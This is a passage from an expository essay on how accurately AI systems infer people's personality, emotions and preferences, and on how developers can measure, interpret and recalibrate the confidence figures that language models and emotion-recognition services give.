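Personality profiles from apps and chatbots usually list statements such as "You are highly extraverted". If "highly" means the top third of people, this is a stronger claim than "above average". Mõttus calculates that 44% of the people a system places in the top third belong there if predicted and actual scores correlate at 0.25, and 55% if they correlate at 0.50. The statement is right more often than wrong only if the correlation exceeds about 0.40. "You are about average" is less reliable still, since only 38% of the people placed in the middle third belong there even at a correlation of 0.50.

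A full profile also contains five such claims. Suppose each claim says only whether a person is above or below average on a trait, and errors on different traits are independent. If predicted and actual scores correlate at 0.56 on every trait, all five claims will be right for about 16% of people. At a correlation of 0.30, that falls to 8%, compared with 3% for coin tosses.

Chatbots' raw scores need converting before anyone can use them in the formula. Piastra and Catellani had GPT-4o rate each trait from −0.5 (does not apply) to +0.5 (applies). The students' own neuroticism scores averaged about zero, but GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.375. A student rated +0.3 has about a 42% chance of being above average in neuroticism, once we allow for the model having rated most of her classmates higher. Without that adjustment, she would probably conclude that she was rather neurotic.

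She got no warning from the model's stated confidence. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a confidence from 0 to 1 with each rating, and its average was highest, at 0.82, for neuroticism, the trait it rated least accurately. In a separate test on tweets, its confidence about openness averaged 0.79, although its openness ratings were essentially uncorrelated with people's self-reports. The prompt never defined what the confidence was a probability of, so we can't call 0.79 wrong the way we could a forecast of a 79% chance of rain. But a user would surely take it as a sign that the rating was reliable.

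### When the questionnaire is at fault

Developers can object that all these figures depend on treating the questionnaire as the truth, even though people's answers vary. When a program's prediction about Anna differs from her questionnaire result, the questionnaire may be wrong.

The standard correction for random errors divides the correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, the same square root used in the Bellcore film study. Reliability is usually the correlation between two sittings of the same test. The short openness test that Kosinski and colleagues used in 2013 had a reliability of only 0.50. Likes correlated with the test score at 0.43, so they remarked that Likes were roughly as informative as the score itself. This is partly because the score was not very informative. Dividing 0.43 by the square root of 0.50 gives 0.61, which raises the chance that someone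 predicted to be one standard deviation above average in openness is in fact above average from 68% to 78%.

The more reliable a test is, the less correcting for its measurement error changes the result. Mõttus puts the two-week reliability of well-established tests close to 0.90. If the 100-question test from 2015 was that reliable, the correction raises the program's correlation from 0.56 to 0.59 and Anna's chance from 75% to 77%. Poor questionnaires can therefore explain some of the weakest results, but correcting for them doesn't justify a confident profile when the correlation is 0.3. Even with a reliability of 0.50, the chance would rise only from 62% to 68%.

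The 68% is the chance that a person will score above average on that particular openness test, while the corrected 78% is the chance that her score would be above average if we could remove the random error, for example by averaging many sittings. The system can honestly state either figure if it makes clear which one it means. The correction should apply only to error in the questionnaire, as Mõttus notes for cases where one measure clearly predicts the other. The program has to work with its own noisy prediction, so we shouldn't correct for that noise as well. If people's openness really changed between the two sittings, the correction treats the change as error and raises the figure too far.

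Dividing by a square root doesn't correct errors that lean in one direction, such as flattery. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 33,033 people, found little sign of self-flattery, as people's average self-ratings were generally about the same as the ratings others gave them. But individual ratings often differ. Self-ratings and ratings by someone who knows the person well typically correlate at about 0.50, so about half of people fall in a different third of the rankings depending on who fills in the form.

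Youyou and colleagues found that judgements from Likes predicted some outcomes in people's lives better than self-ratings did, which is the best argument for trusting a program over a questionnaire. Likes may contain information that people leave out of their answers, but they may also predict an outcome directly. For example, someone who Likes several brands of vodka probably drinks, whatever her personality. Her Likes are then evidence of her habits, but they give the developer no reason to raise the 75% for her extraversion.

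## Check emotion predictions against what people say they felt

Emotion researchers often have no self-report to compare with a prediction, whereas personality researchers nearly always have the person's own questionnaire. Many emotion tests count a prediction as correct if it matches the expression an actor was trying to make or the emotion onlookers thought they saw. A system can therefore score very well without anyone knowing how the person felt. According to Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*, most algorithms that companies advertise as recognising emotion "are designed to recognize expressions" rather than feelings.

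### What a high score on posed faces measures

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 672 expressions posed by 43 actors, showing emotions such as happiness, fear and disgust. GPT-4o and Gemini gave the intended label more than 80% of the time, about as often as people do. They did best on happy faces and worst on frightened ones, which they often labelled as surprised. But an actor who looks frightened for a photographer is probably quite calm, and the answer "calm" would be scored as wrong even if it correctly described what the actor felt.

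A system that scores well on one collection of facial expressions may score poorly on another. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* reports an average accuracy of about 74% on two collections, 44% on a third and 36% on CREMA-D, a collection of clips of actors. The general-purpose models were heavily biased towards predicting "happy", and on CREMA-D several of them almost never identified fear, disgust or anger correctly.

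*Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in older Gemini models. The best model recognised 85% of positive acted gestures but only 59% of negative ones, while people recognised about 76% of both. This model's overall accuracy of 71% could easily mislead a clinic that wanted to detect distress.

*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 portraits made by image generators, so the faces showed no real person's feelings. Four psychology experts had rated the portraits from 0 to 7 on 40 emotions, and they often disagreed. For one portrait, an expert gave relief a 7 and two others gave it 0. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements most. Pairs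 of experts averaged 0.20 across all 40 emotions and 0.47 on the five they agreed about most.

On those five emotions, eleven language models that accept images averaged 0.43 when they wrote out their ratings. When the researchers asked about one emotion at a time and used the probability each model assigned to "yes", the average rose to 0.55, and every model agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did. Prompt wording can matter even more. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than chance with a prompt that demanded exactly 25 emotions per face but reached 0.43 with another prompt, so a published score depends partly on how the question was asked.

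These are good results for predicting what experts will see in a face. As Hallmen and colleagues point out, the ratings record what observers perceive, "not what anyone felt".

### When authors label their own posts

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who marked every emotion expressed in each of their own posts from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people also labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the posts too, and the study used their majority vote as the models' answer.

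The researchers scored the labels with a measure called F1. Suppose authors marked joy in 20 posts out of 100. A model marks it in 25, and 10 of these are among the authors' 20. The model's precision, the share of its "joy" labels that authors confirm, is 10 out of 25, or 40%. Its recall, the share of the authors' joyful posts that it finds, is 10 out of 20, or 50%. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

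The F1 here is 0.44. Accuracy would overstate performance, because a program that never marked joy would label 80 of the 100 posts correctly, even though its F1 would be zero.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad emotion groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| People who shared the author's demographics | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
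| Other people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

(Each figure is an average over the emotions, so the F1 column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

The models came out ahead on recall because they tended to mark more emotions per post and so found more of the ones the authors had marked. But their precision, the share of the emotions they marked that the author had marked too, averaged only 38%, no better than for people from the author's own demographic group. Someone who reads "this person is excited" on a screen mainly needs to know the precision, because it shows how often such claims are true.

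Near-synonyms don't account for most of the errors. The models still scored only 0.54 when the labels were merged into seven broad groups, so that admiration and approval both counted as joy. Adding the author's age, gender and race to the prompt made almost no practical difference. Models and people both did well on posts with explicit wording, such as "thank you" for gratitude, but badly on less explicit ones. One of these introduced a pet dove, and its author had labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism.

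The writers' own labels are also an imperfect record of what they felt. Li and colleagues asked which emotions a post expressed, which may differ from what its writer felt at the time, and some of the posts were up to a year old. The researchers thought about 9% of the labels had no reasonable basis in the post, but kept them because nobody could check them against the writer's feelings. Writers also labelled each post only once, so we don't know how closely a second set of labels would match the first. Inconsistent labelling probably explains some of the gap between 0.40 and a perfect score.

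Observers' labels also differ from self-reports outside social media. In simulated customer-service conversations, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found agreement of only about 0.21 between participants' reports of their own emotions and outside annotators' labels, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why agreement among models proves little

The five models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did. On average across emotions, the models were unanimous in 84% of posts about whether the emotion was present, compared with 70% for the annotators. A developer might take this as a sign that the models are reliable, and show high confidence whenever all five agree.

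However, authors marked about 6% of their posts, or roughly 46, as neutral, while the models' majority vote labeled only about one post in the whole collection neutral. The vote therefore differed from the author's label on nearly every post the author had marked neutral.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each judge's rating is the sum of what the person felt, an error that all the judges share, and an error of that judge's own. A shared error might come from exclamation marks, which look like excitement to everyone. If the feeling has a variance of 1, the shared error a variance of $s$ and the judge's own error a variance of $e$, and the three are independent, then

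$$\text{agreement between two judges} = \frac{1+s}{1+s+e}, \qquad \text{correlation with the feeling} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s+e}}$$

The table uses invented values.

| Judges | Shared error | Own error | Agreement between two judges | Correlation with the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Models with the same shared error | 1 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Models with a large shared error | 8 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

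Between the last two rows, agreement rises while the correlation with the feeling falls by half. Adding more models to the vote removes only the errors they don't share, so the correlation in the last row would stay at 0.33 even with a thousand models. Language models probably share large errors because they learn from much the same text. Developers can measure those errors only by asking the people being judged what they felt.

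### What a voice reveals about the speaker

Speech gives a system tone and pace as well as words. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips that listeners had rated for activation (how calm or excited the speaker seemed) and valence (how negative or positive the emotion seemed). They then tested these and other models on 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers had rated their own activation and valence after each monologue.

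The researchers used the concordance correlation coefficient, which is stricter than an ordinary correlation because it also penalises predictions with the wrong average or the wrong spread:

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2r\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary correlation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations of the predictions and the self-reports. Suppose five speakers rate themselves 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the concordance is only 0.5 because every prediction is two points too high.

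The best audio model's activation predictions scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of the monologues, but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. No model tested scored above about 0.13 against the speakers' ratings of activation. Valence was moderately predictable, with most models scoring between 0.26 and 0.34.

Human observers had the same problem. Their activation ratings had almost no relation to the speakers' own (−0.04), while their valence ratings were more closely related (0.30). A model that learns to imitate observers is unlikely to detect what they miss. Observers may miss activation because people who feel very agitated can still speak slowly and evenly.

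El-Tawil and colleagues also used a set of acted conversations in which the speakers had watched recordings of themselves before rating their emotions. Observers matched these speakers' ratings much better, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence, and the best model reached 0.53 and 0.42. Actors try to make emotions visible, which should make them easier to recognize. A speaker who watches a recording of herself also sees and hears the same things as an observer, so she may partly rate her performance instead of what she remembers feeling. The two collections differ in both respects, so we can't tell from this comparison which matters more. A company that validated its product only against ratings of this second kind would learn little about how well it predicts feelings in the moment.

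The most promising result is that predictions were more accurate when the content seemed to matter personally to the speaker. The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate this significance from 1 to 5. In the unscripted monologues, the same model's valence predictions reached a concordance of 0.8 at the highest level and 0.49 at the next, while predictions at the two lowest levels were close to useless. Across both collections, concordance for the most significant content was about 0.6 to 0.8. A woman who describes her father's illness probably has a strong feeling and says a good deal about it. A system can estimate significance from the transcript before it predicts anything, so a developer could use the estimate to decide when to give a number.

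I would want to see this repeated before relying on it. The speakers didn't rate the significance themselves, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the model's ratings for obvious errors. Splitting 273 monologues into five levels also leaves some small groups. And people may simply have more extreme feelings about things that matter to them. Very different feelings are easier to tell apart than similar ones, so a wider spread would raise the concordance even if the system were no better at judging any particular degree of feeling. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because significant stories could be more extreme in both directions.

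### How models can beat people and still miss the feeling

Other studies seem to reach contradictory conclusions about language models. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that models have difficulty predicting the emotions people say they feel. They hid the emotion words in more than 33,000 Reddit posts whose writers had named their own feelings, then had 14 language models fill them in. GPT-4o supplied the exact word 31% of the time, and 36% when it was first shown four similar posts with their answers. The figure was still only 44% when a different word counted as correct if it had the same basic emotions and the same positive or negative tone. Giving GPT-4o the full text of a long post instead of an extract didn't help.

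In May 2026, the Hebrew University study *Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues) reported that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini matched or beat people at inferring emotions. The models received only transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. The 127 students in the comparison read the same transcripts or watched the original videos, which also conveyed facial expressions and tone of voice. Research on this ability, which psychologists call empathic accuracy, usually scores guesses against the storytellers' own ratings, so the result reflects more than agreement among onlookers.

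The difference in tasks is part of the explanation. Emotional stories from people's own lives are the kind of personally significant material on which El-Tawil and colleagues got their best results, but choosing one word from hundreds is much harder than judging how positive or negative a story is. GPT-4o would be marked wrong for answering "angry" when the author wrote "furious", although most readers would say it had understood.

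The standard used to judge a prediction matters at least as much. In a second experiment, Shu and colleagues took 213 posts for which GPT-4o and the author chose different emotion words, and asked three emotion experts which word fitted better, without telling them who had chosen each one. By majority vote, the experts preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. The result was close, and the experts were unanimous on only about a third of the posts. Still, if their judgement had been the standard, GPT-4o would have scored slightly higher than the authors at naming the authors' own feelings. The experts often preferred GPT-4o's words because they were more specific or better fitted the definition of an emotion, and tended to choose an author's word because it suited the context.

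"Better than people" is also an easy standard to meet, as the annotators' scores in Li's study show. A model can meet it by estimating the typical judgement, as GPT-5.4 did with the life stories. In the study of generated portraits, a single expert agreed with another at 0.47, while the average of three experts agreed with a fourth at 0.56. Only one of the eleven models clearly beat the three-expert average.

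*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests of emotional knowledge, compared with 56% for people. These tests have answer keys, and a high score shows that a model knows how people generally feel and behave in emotional situations.

### What the services say their scores mean

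Companies that sell emotion recognition mostly describe their products accurately in their documentation. Amazon defines its figure as the "level of confidence in the determination", and *AWSRekognitionEmotion*, its reference for app developers, explains that the service is "only making a determination of the physical appearance of a person's face". The output "SAD, 96" therefore means 96% confidence that a face looks sad. It would be correct for someone pretending to be sad, which is Amazon's own example. The definition also doesn't require the figure to be calibrated, even for how faces look.

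Hume AI calls its current scores probabilities, and offers them for up to 48 expressions in a face and 415 in speech. On its website, Hume AI has said that its scores reflect the "confidence and intensity" with which someone might associate a behaviour with a feeling, and that its models do not attempt to predict what the person is experiencing. Hume AI's *Facial expression*, the documentation for an older face model, also describes a "detection confidence", which is easy to confuse with these scores but is the probability that the thing in the picture is a face.

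The test on generated portraits supports Hume's description. After Hallmen and colleagues rescaled the scores from Hume's face model, the scores agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But the model gave 31 of the 40 emotions a score above zero on every portrait, whereas an expert typically marked about eight. The scores were useful for ranking faces, but a buyer would need people's answers to work out what a given score meant.

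Buyers and users often want to know what people feel. Jisc's *Face Emotion Detection*, a demonstration of Amazon's service from a British education technology organisation, describes the analysis as an attempt "to determine human emotions", though it mentions doubts about whether faces reveal mental states. According to a customer story by Serena Wang, call centres and correctional departments use a product built on Hume's scores to detect frustration and confusion. Even a company's own staff can blur the distinction between showing an emotion and feeling it. When Gizmodo asked in 2019 what could justify detecting fear, an Amazon spokesperson suggested criminal, human trafficking and missing-children cases. Investigators in such cases would presumably want to know whether someone was afraid, not just whether she looked afraid.

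In AOL's *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*, a journalist declared love to Hume's voice system and received 1 out of 1 for "love" and 0.642 for "adoration". The system failed to detect any negative feeling, which the journalist thought might be due to bad acting. The score may have been a reasonable measure of what the words and voice conveyed, but it was absurd as a claim about what the journalist felt towards a piece of software.

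A business that collects self-reports can use them to convert a score for how people sound into a probability that they will report the feeling. Suppose a call centre takes 100 callers with a frustration score of 0.68, and 68 of them do sound frustrated to a typical listener. The centre then asks all 100 how they felt. Of the 68 who sounded frustrated, 60% (about 41 people) say they were, as do 25% (8 people) of the other 32. The probability that a caller with this score will report being frustrated is therefore about 49%, so a supervisor who read 0.68 as the probability that a caller felt frustrated would be overconfident by 19 percentage points.

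### Emotional claims that could carry a number

A system could put a number on how someone comes across if it names the observers, as in "About 70% of listeners would say she sounds frustrated." This works only for emotions that observers can agree on. The experts who rated the generated portraits agreed reasonably well on amusement and anger, but they agreed slightly less than chance would predict on interest, so a percentage for how interested a still face looks would mean very little.

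Among claims about feelings, the best candidate for numeric confidence is a prediction of whether someone will report a positive or negative feeling about something that matters to them. The formula used for Anna's extraversion gives a rough idea of how confident a system could be. With a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, a prediction one standard deviation above average means a 77% to 91% chance that the person's own rating will be above average. For monologues in general, the correlation is 0.3 and the chance is 62%. For activation, the correlation is 0.03 and the chance is 51%, so a system that hears an excited voice has no basis for telling anyone how worked up the speaker feels. These figures show how informative the predictions are, but a developer would still have to test any probability the system displayed.

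Named emotions in text are an intermediate case. A developer could probably justify a numeric confidence for gratitude in a message that thanks someone, but not for relief or realisation, which both people and models identified poorly in Li's study. No one could justify a number for a felt emotion from a still face alone, however accurate the system is on actors' faces.

The partner's "Fine." contains no explicit emotional language, and a chatbot that sees only that message lacks the surrounding conversation. Li and colleagues found both problems among the posts that outsiders misjudged most. The chatbot could still give the man the base rate for cancelled dinners, but it would need evidence from people who had sent similar replies before raising that figure because of her wording.

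## Obtain a confidence figure from a language model

A language model will give a percentage for almost any claim about a person, even with very little evidence. Developers usually obtain the figure by reading the probabilities the model uses to select its words, by asking it to state a number, or by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. These methods measure different things, and none directly measures the chance that the claim is true.

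Suppose a booking app uses a language model to choose between a quiet restaurant and a lively one for Maya, a 67-year-old retired teacher. The app's question is "Would this user prefer the quiet restaurant?" The answer is yes if someone describes both restaurants to Maya, without showing her the prediction, and she picks the quiet one.

### Three numbers for one dinner

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. For example, a developer might tell the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", and the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.15. The remaining 0.25 is spread over other tokens, such as "She" or "Probably". Dividing 0.60 by 0.75, the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", gives a token probability of 80% for "Yes".

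This is the probability that the model will write "Yes" rather than "No". In a model that has only learned to predict text, such probabilities often match the share of answers that are correct, but the extra training that turns it into a chatbot tends to make them less accurate. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models before and after this training on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers among answers grouped by similar confidence, rose by 13. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily have better calibrated probabilities. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), a larger model was more accurate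 than a smaller one at predicting which comments users would like, but its calibration was worse.

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, and they are hard to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so she would prefer the quiet one", the model is almost certain to write "Yes" next, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they tried to compare token probabilities with stated confidence.

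The developer can instead ask the model, "From 0 to 100, how likely is it that this user would prefer the quiet restaurant?" The model might write "85". Researchers call this verbalised confidence. The model generates the number in the same way as any other text, so the number can reflect habits in human writing. When Michael and colleagues asked models about life expectancy, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from models that reason at length. The 85 may therefore mean little more than "fairly likely". *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also found that rewording the prompt without changing its meaning moved the confidence figures for 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold, although the answers hadn't changed.

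The developer measures agreement by asking the original question 50 times in separate conversations. Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so the answers can differ. If the model reasons before each answer and 47 of the 50 answers are "Yes", the agreement is 94%, which shows how consistently the model reaches that answer. Without the reasoning, the count would add little to the model's probability of picking "Yes", because a model that picks "Yes" with a probability of 80% will write it in about 80% of samples.

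Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the numbers models stated were usually better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples, often with half the calibration error. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. Later comparisons conflict, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which method does better can depend on how researchers run the comparison, even when the answers are identical. A developer therefore has to compare the methods on the kind of claim the app will make.

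### Agreement can come from a stereotype

The 50 samples behind the 94%, the most impressive-looking of Maya's three figures, all start from the same few facts, so they aren't independent evidence about her. Each time, "67" and "retired teacher" make the model likely to predict a quiet dinner. If only 60% of retired teachers her age would choose the quiet restaurant, the model should report 60% when it has no other information about her. Another thousand samples would measure more precisely how often the model predicts a quiet dinner, but they would add no information about Maya, who may love noisy tapas bars.

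*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows that a model's predictions about people can be consistent without being accurate. The researchers gave models the demographic profiles of real Americans and asked how each person had answered questions about social attitudes. When they ran the same prompts twice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.1% of its predictions and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 2.6%, but the models predicted only 56% and 59% of people's answers correctly. A lookup table that gave the most common answer among people with similar demographics also got 59% right.

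The models' predictions also depended far more on demographics than people's answers do. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' predictions. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias towards the group's typical answers in a survey of people's values. For 81% of people, GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to those typical answers than the person's own answers were. Answers from another member of the same group were closer than the person's own for only about 50% of people.

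Some of this pull is correct, as it was for the personality predictions that clustered around the average. The error is to treat the consistency of a best guess as the probability that it is right. A lookup table gives the same answer every time, so its answers agree 100% of the time, even on a question that splits the group 51 to 49.

The same thing happens with factual questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate course asked OpenAI models difficult questions, repeating each one 50 times. For about three-quarters of a set of four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. As with the emotion labels, models from different companies shared errors. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 14, about twice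 as often as their general preferences among the options would predict.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, so more reasoning may not fix the problems of an old model like GPT-4.1. Taking a majority vote can also make errors more likely. If a model gives the wrong answer in 70% of samples, the majority will be wrong 78% of the time with three samples and more than 99% of the time with 51.

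Agreement still has some value, because Ding found that answers with higher agreement were more often correct in every comparison, though the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. Low agreement shows that the model has no stable answer, as when 26 of the 50 samples favour the quiet restaurant. When agreement is high, the developer can vary the prompt instead of repeating it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of predictions, which repeated runs of one prompt would not have revealed. The developer could also add to the prompt that Maya books a table at a jazz club every Friday. If the agreement stays at 94%, the model is probably responding to her age and job.

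### How stated confidence compares with accuracy

Michael and colleagues tested verbalised confidence in 11 models and published their plan in advance. The six sets of questions included science trivia, reading comprehension and logic problems. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

That average hides errors in both directions. The researchers built one of the six sets, LifeEval, to vary a question's difficulty without changing its subject. They gave a model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess the person's age at death. The model also had to state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables, which record how many people die at each age, supplied the correct probability for any guess.

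| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Average correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models' stated confidence rose and fell with the correct probability, but too little, so the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. Models that reason at length did much better. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the correct probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models, and their average calibration error was about 4 points, compared with 15.

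In LifeEval, as in the question about Maya, the model is given only a few facts about a person's group, and the best answer is a base rate. The good results therefore suggest that reasoning models can state a base rate sensibly when one is available. But life tables are public, so the models may have seen them during training, whereas nobody has published a table of how many retired teachers prefer quiet restaurants.

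ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each, and ran the whole test three times. Some questions required arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A final group was practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers scored stated confidence with the Brier score and compared the models with a calibrated guesser, who picks an option at random and always states 25%. Being right a quarter of the time, the guesser scores

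$$0.25 \times (0.25 - 1)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.25 - 0)^2 = 0.1875$$

Five of the 15 models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

A model that scores worse than the guesser isn't necessarily badly calibrated. A model that gets half the questions right and states 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. The guesser scores better because its answers are predictably wrong. This doesn't explain the worst score, 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which would have scored 0.25 by stating 50% every time. Flash-Lite was one of the newer models in the test, so a developer can't assume that the latest release will give the best probabilities.

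### The model's own answers get higher confidence

A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were in it. The same answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. When models had to state a percentage, their confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average if the answer appeared to be their own. When they had to choose from phrases such as "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points.

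The booking app can easily reduce this bias. After the model recommends the quiet restaurant, the app can open a new conversation, present the recommendation as a user's suggestion, and ask how likely it is to be right, instead of asking the model "How sure are you?" This won't remove all the overconfidence. When the researchers asked about all four options of a question in turn, the four confidences should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged at least 135% even with the answers in the user's message. The experiments also covered only questions with objective answers, so the size of the benefit for a question about Maya's taste is unknown.

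Verbalised confidence may reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well confidence predicted correctness by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 50%. The same calculation, comparing answers the model kept with answers it withdrew, measured how well confidence predicted commitment. Stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness by 16 percentage points on average, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

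Such a gap can arise even if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withdraws every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will predict withdrawal very well. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for in four models that answered without reasoning. What remained still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, but it predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance. So when the booking app's model states 85%, part of that figure may reflect a tendency, unrelated to Maya, to recommend the quiet restaurant.

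The case for token probabilities is weaker for models that reason before answering. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons where both were available.

The app also should not rely on the model to abstain when a mistake would be serious. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a 10-point penalty, answering is better than abstaining, on average, only if the chance of being right is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was 100 points, and their stated confidence barely changed. They lost fewer points when the researchers made the choice for them, counting an answer only if the model's stated confidence met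 the threshold for that penalty.

### Correct the number with known answers

If a model is predictably overconfident, a developer can correct its confidence figures without retraining it. In this process, called recalibration, the developer measures how often the model's past claims were true at each level of confidence, then uses the results to adjust the confidence figures for new claims.

Suppose 1,000 users of the booking app say which restaurant they prefer without seeing the model's prediction. Of the claims to which the model gave 90%, 70% prove true, and of those to which it gave 60%, half do. A common method called Platt scaling fits a smooth curve through such results:

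$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, $q$ is the corrected one, and the developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the known cases. For these two results, $a$ is about 0.47 and $b$ about −0.19. The model gave Maya 85%, which is odds of 85 to 15, or 5.67, with a natural logarithm of 1.73. Multiplying by 0.47 and subtracting 0.19 gives 0.63, which converts back to a probability of 65%. The app should therefore treat the model's 85% as 65%.

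Correcting the 90% claims to 70% lowers their Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. The developer should confirm the improvement on users whose answers were not used to fit the correction. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) ran a similar check for a small Llama model on factual questions, fitting the correction on half the cases and testing it on the other half. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 57 percentage points to less than one. Temperature scaling, a simpler method that keeps $b$ at zero, cut it only to 30. With $b$ at zero, a stated confidence of 50% stays at 50%, and one above 50% can never be corrected to below 50%, however often such claims prove false.

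A calibration error below one point is no evidence of resolution, and recalibration can't add resolution. As long as $a$ is positive, neither method changes the order in which the model ranks its claims. If the model gave 85% to a claim about Maya and to one about a nightclub owner, both claims now get 65%.

### Corrections learned on trivia may fail on people

A correction learned from trivia, where known answers are plentiful, may be wrong for Maya, partly because the base rates differ. Suppose that in both settings the model is three times as likely to state 90% for a true claim as for a false one. If three-quarters of the trivia claims are true, the odds that a claim is true start at 3 to 1. A stated 90% triples them to 9 to 1, which is 90%, so the figure needs no correction. If only half of the app's users prefer the quiet restaurant, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 3 to 1, so a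 stated 90% should be corrected to 75%.

The factor of three may not hold either. A model may have read the answer to a trivia question during training, and its confidence may be higher when it has. It has probably never read anything about Maya's taste in restaurants, so a stated 90% could be almost as common for users who prefer the lively place as for those who prefer the quiet one.

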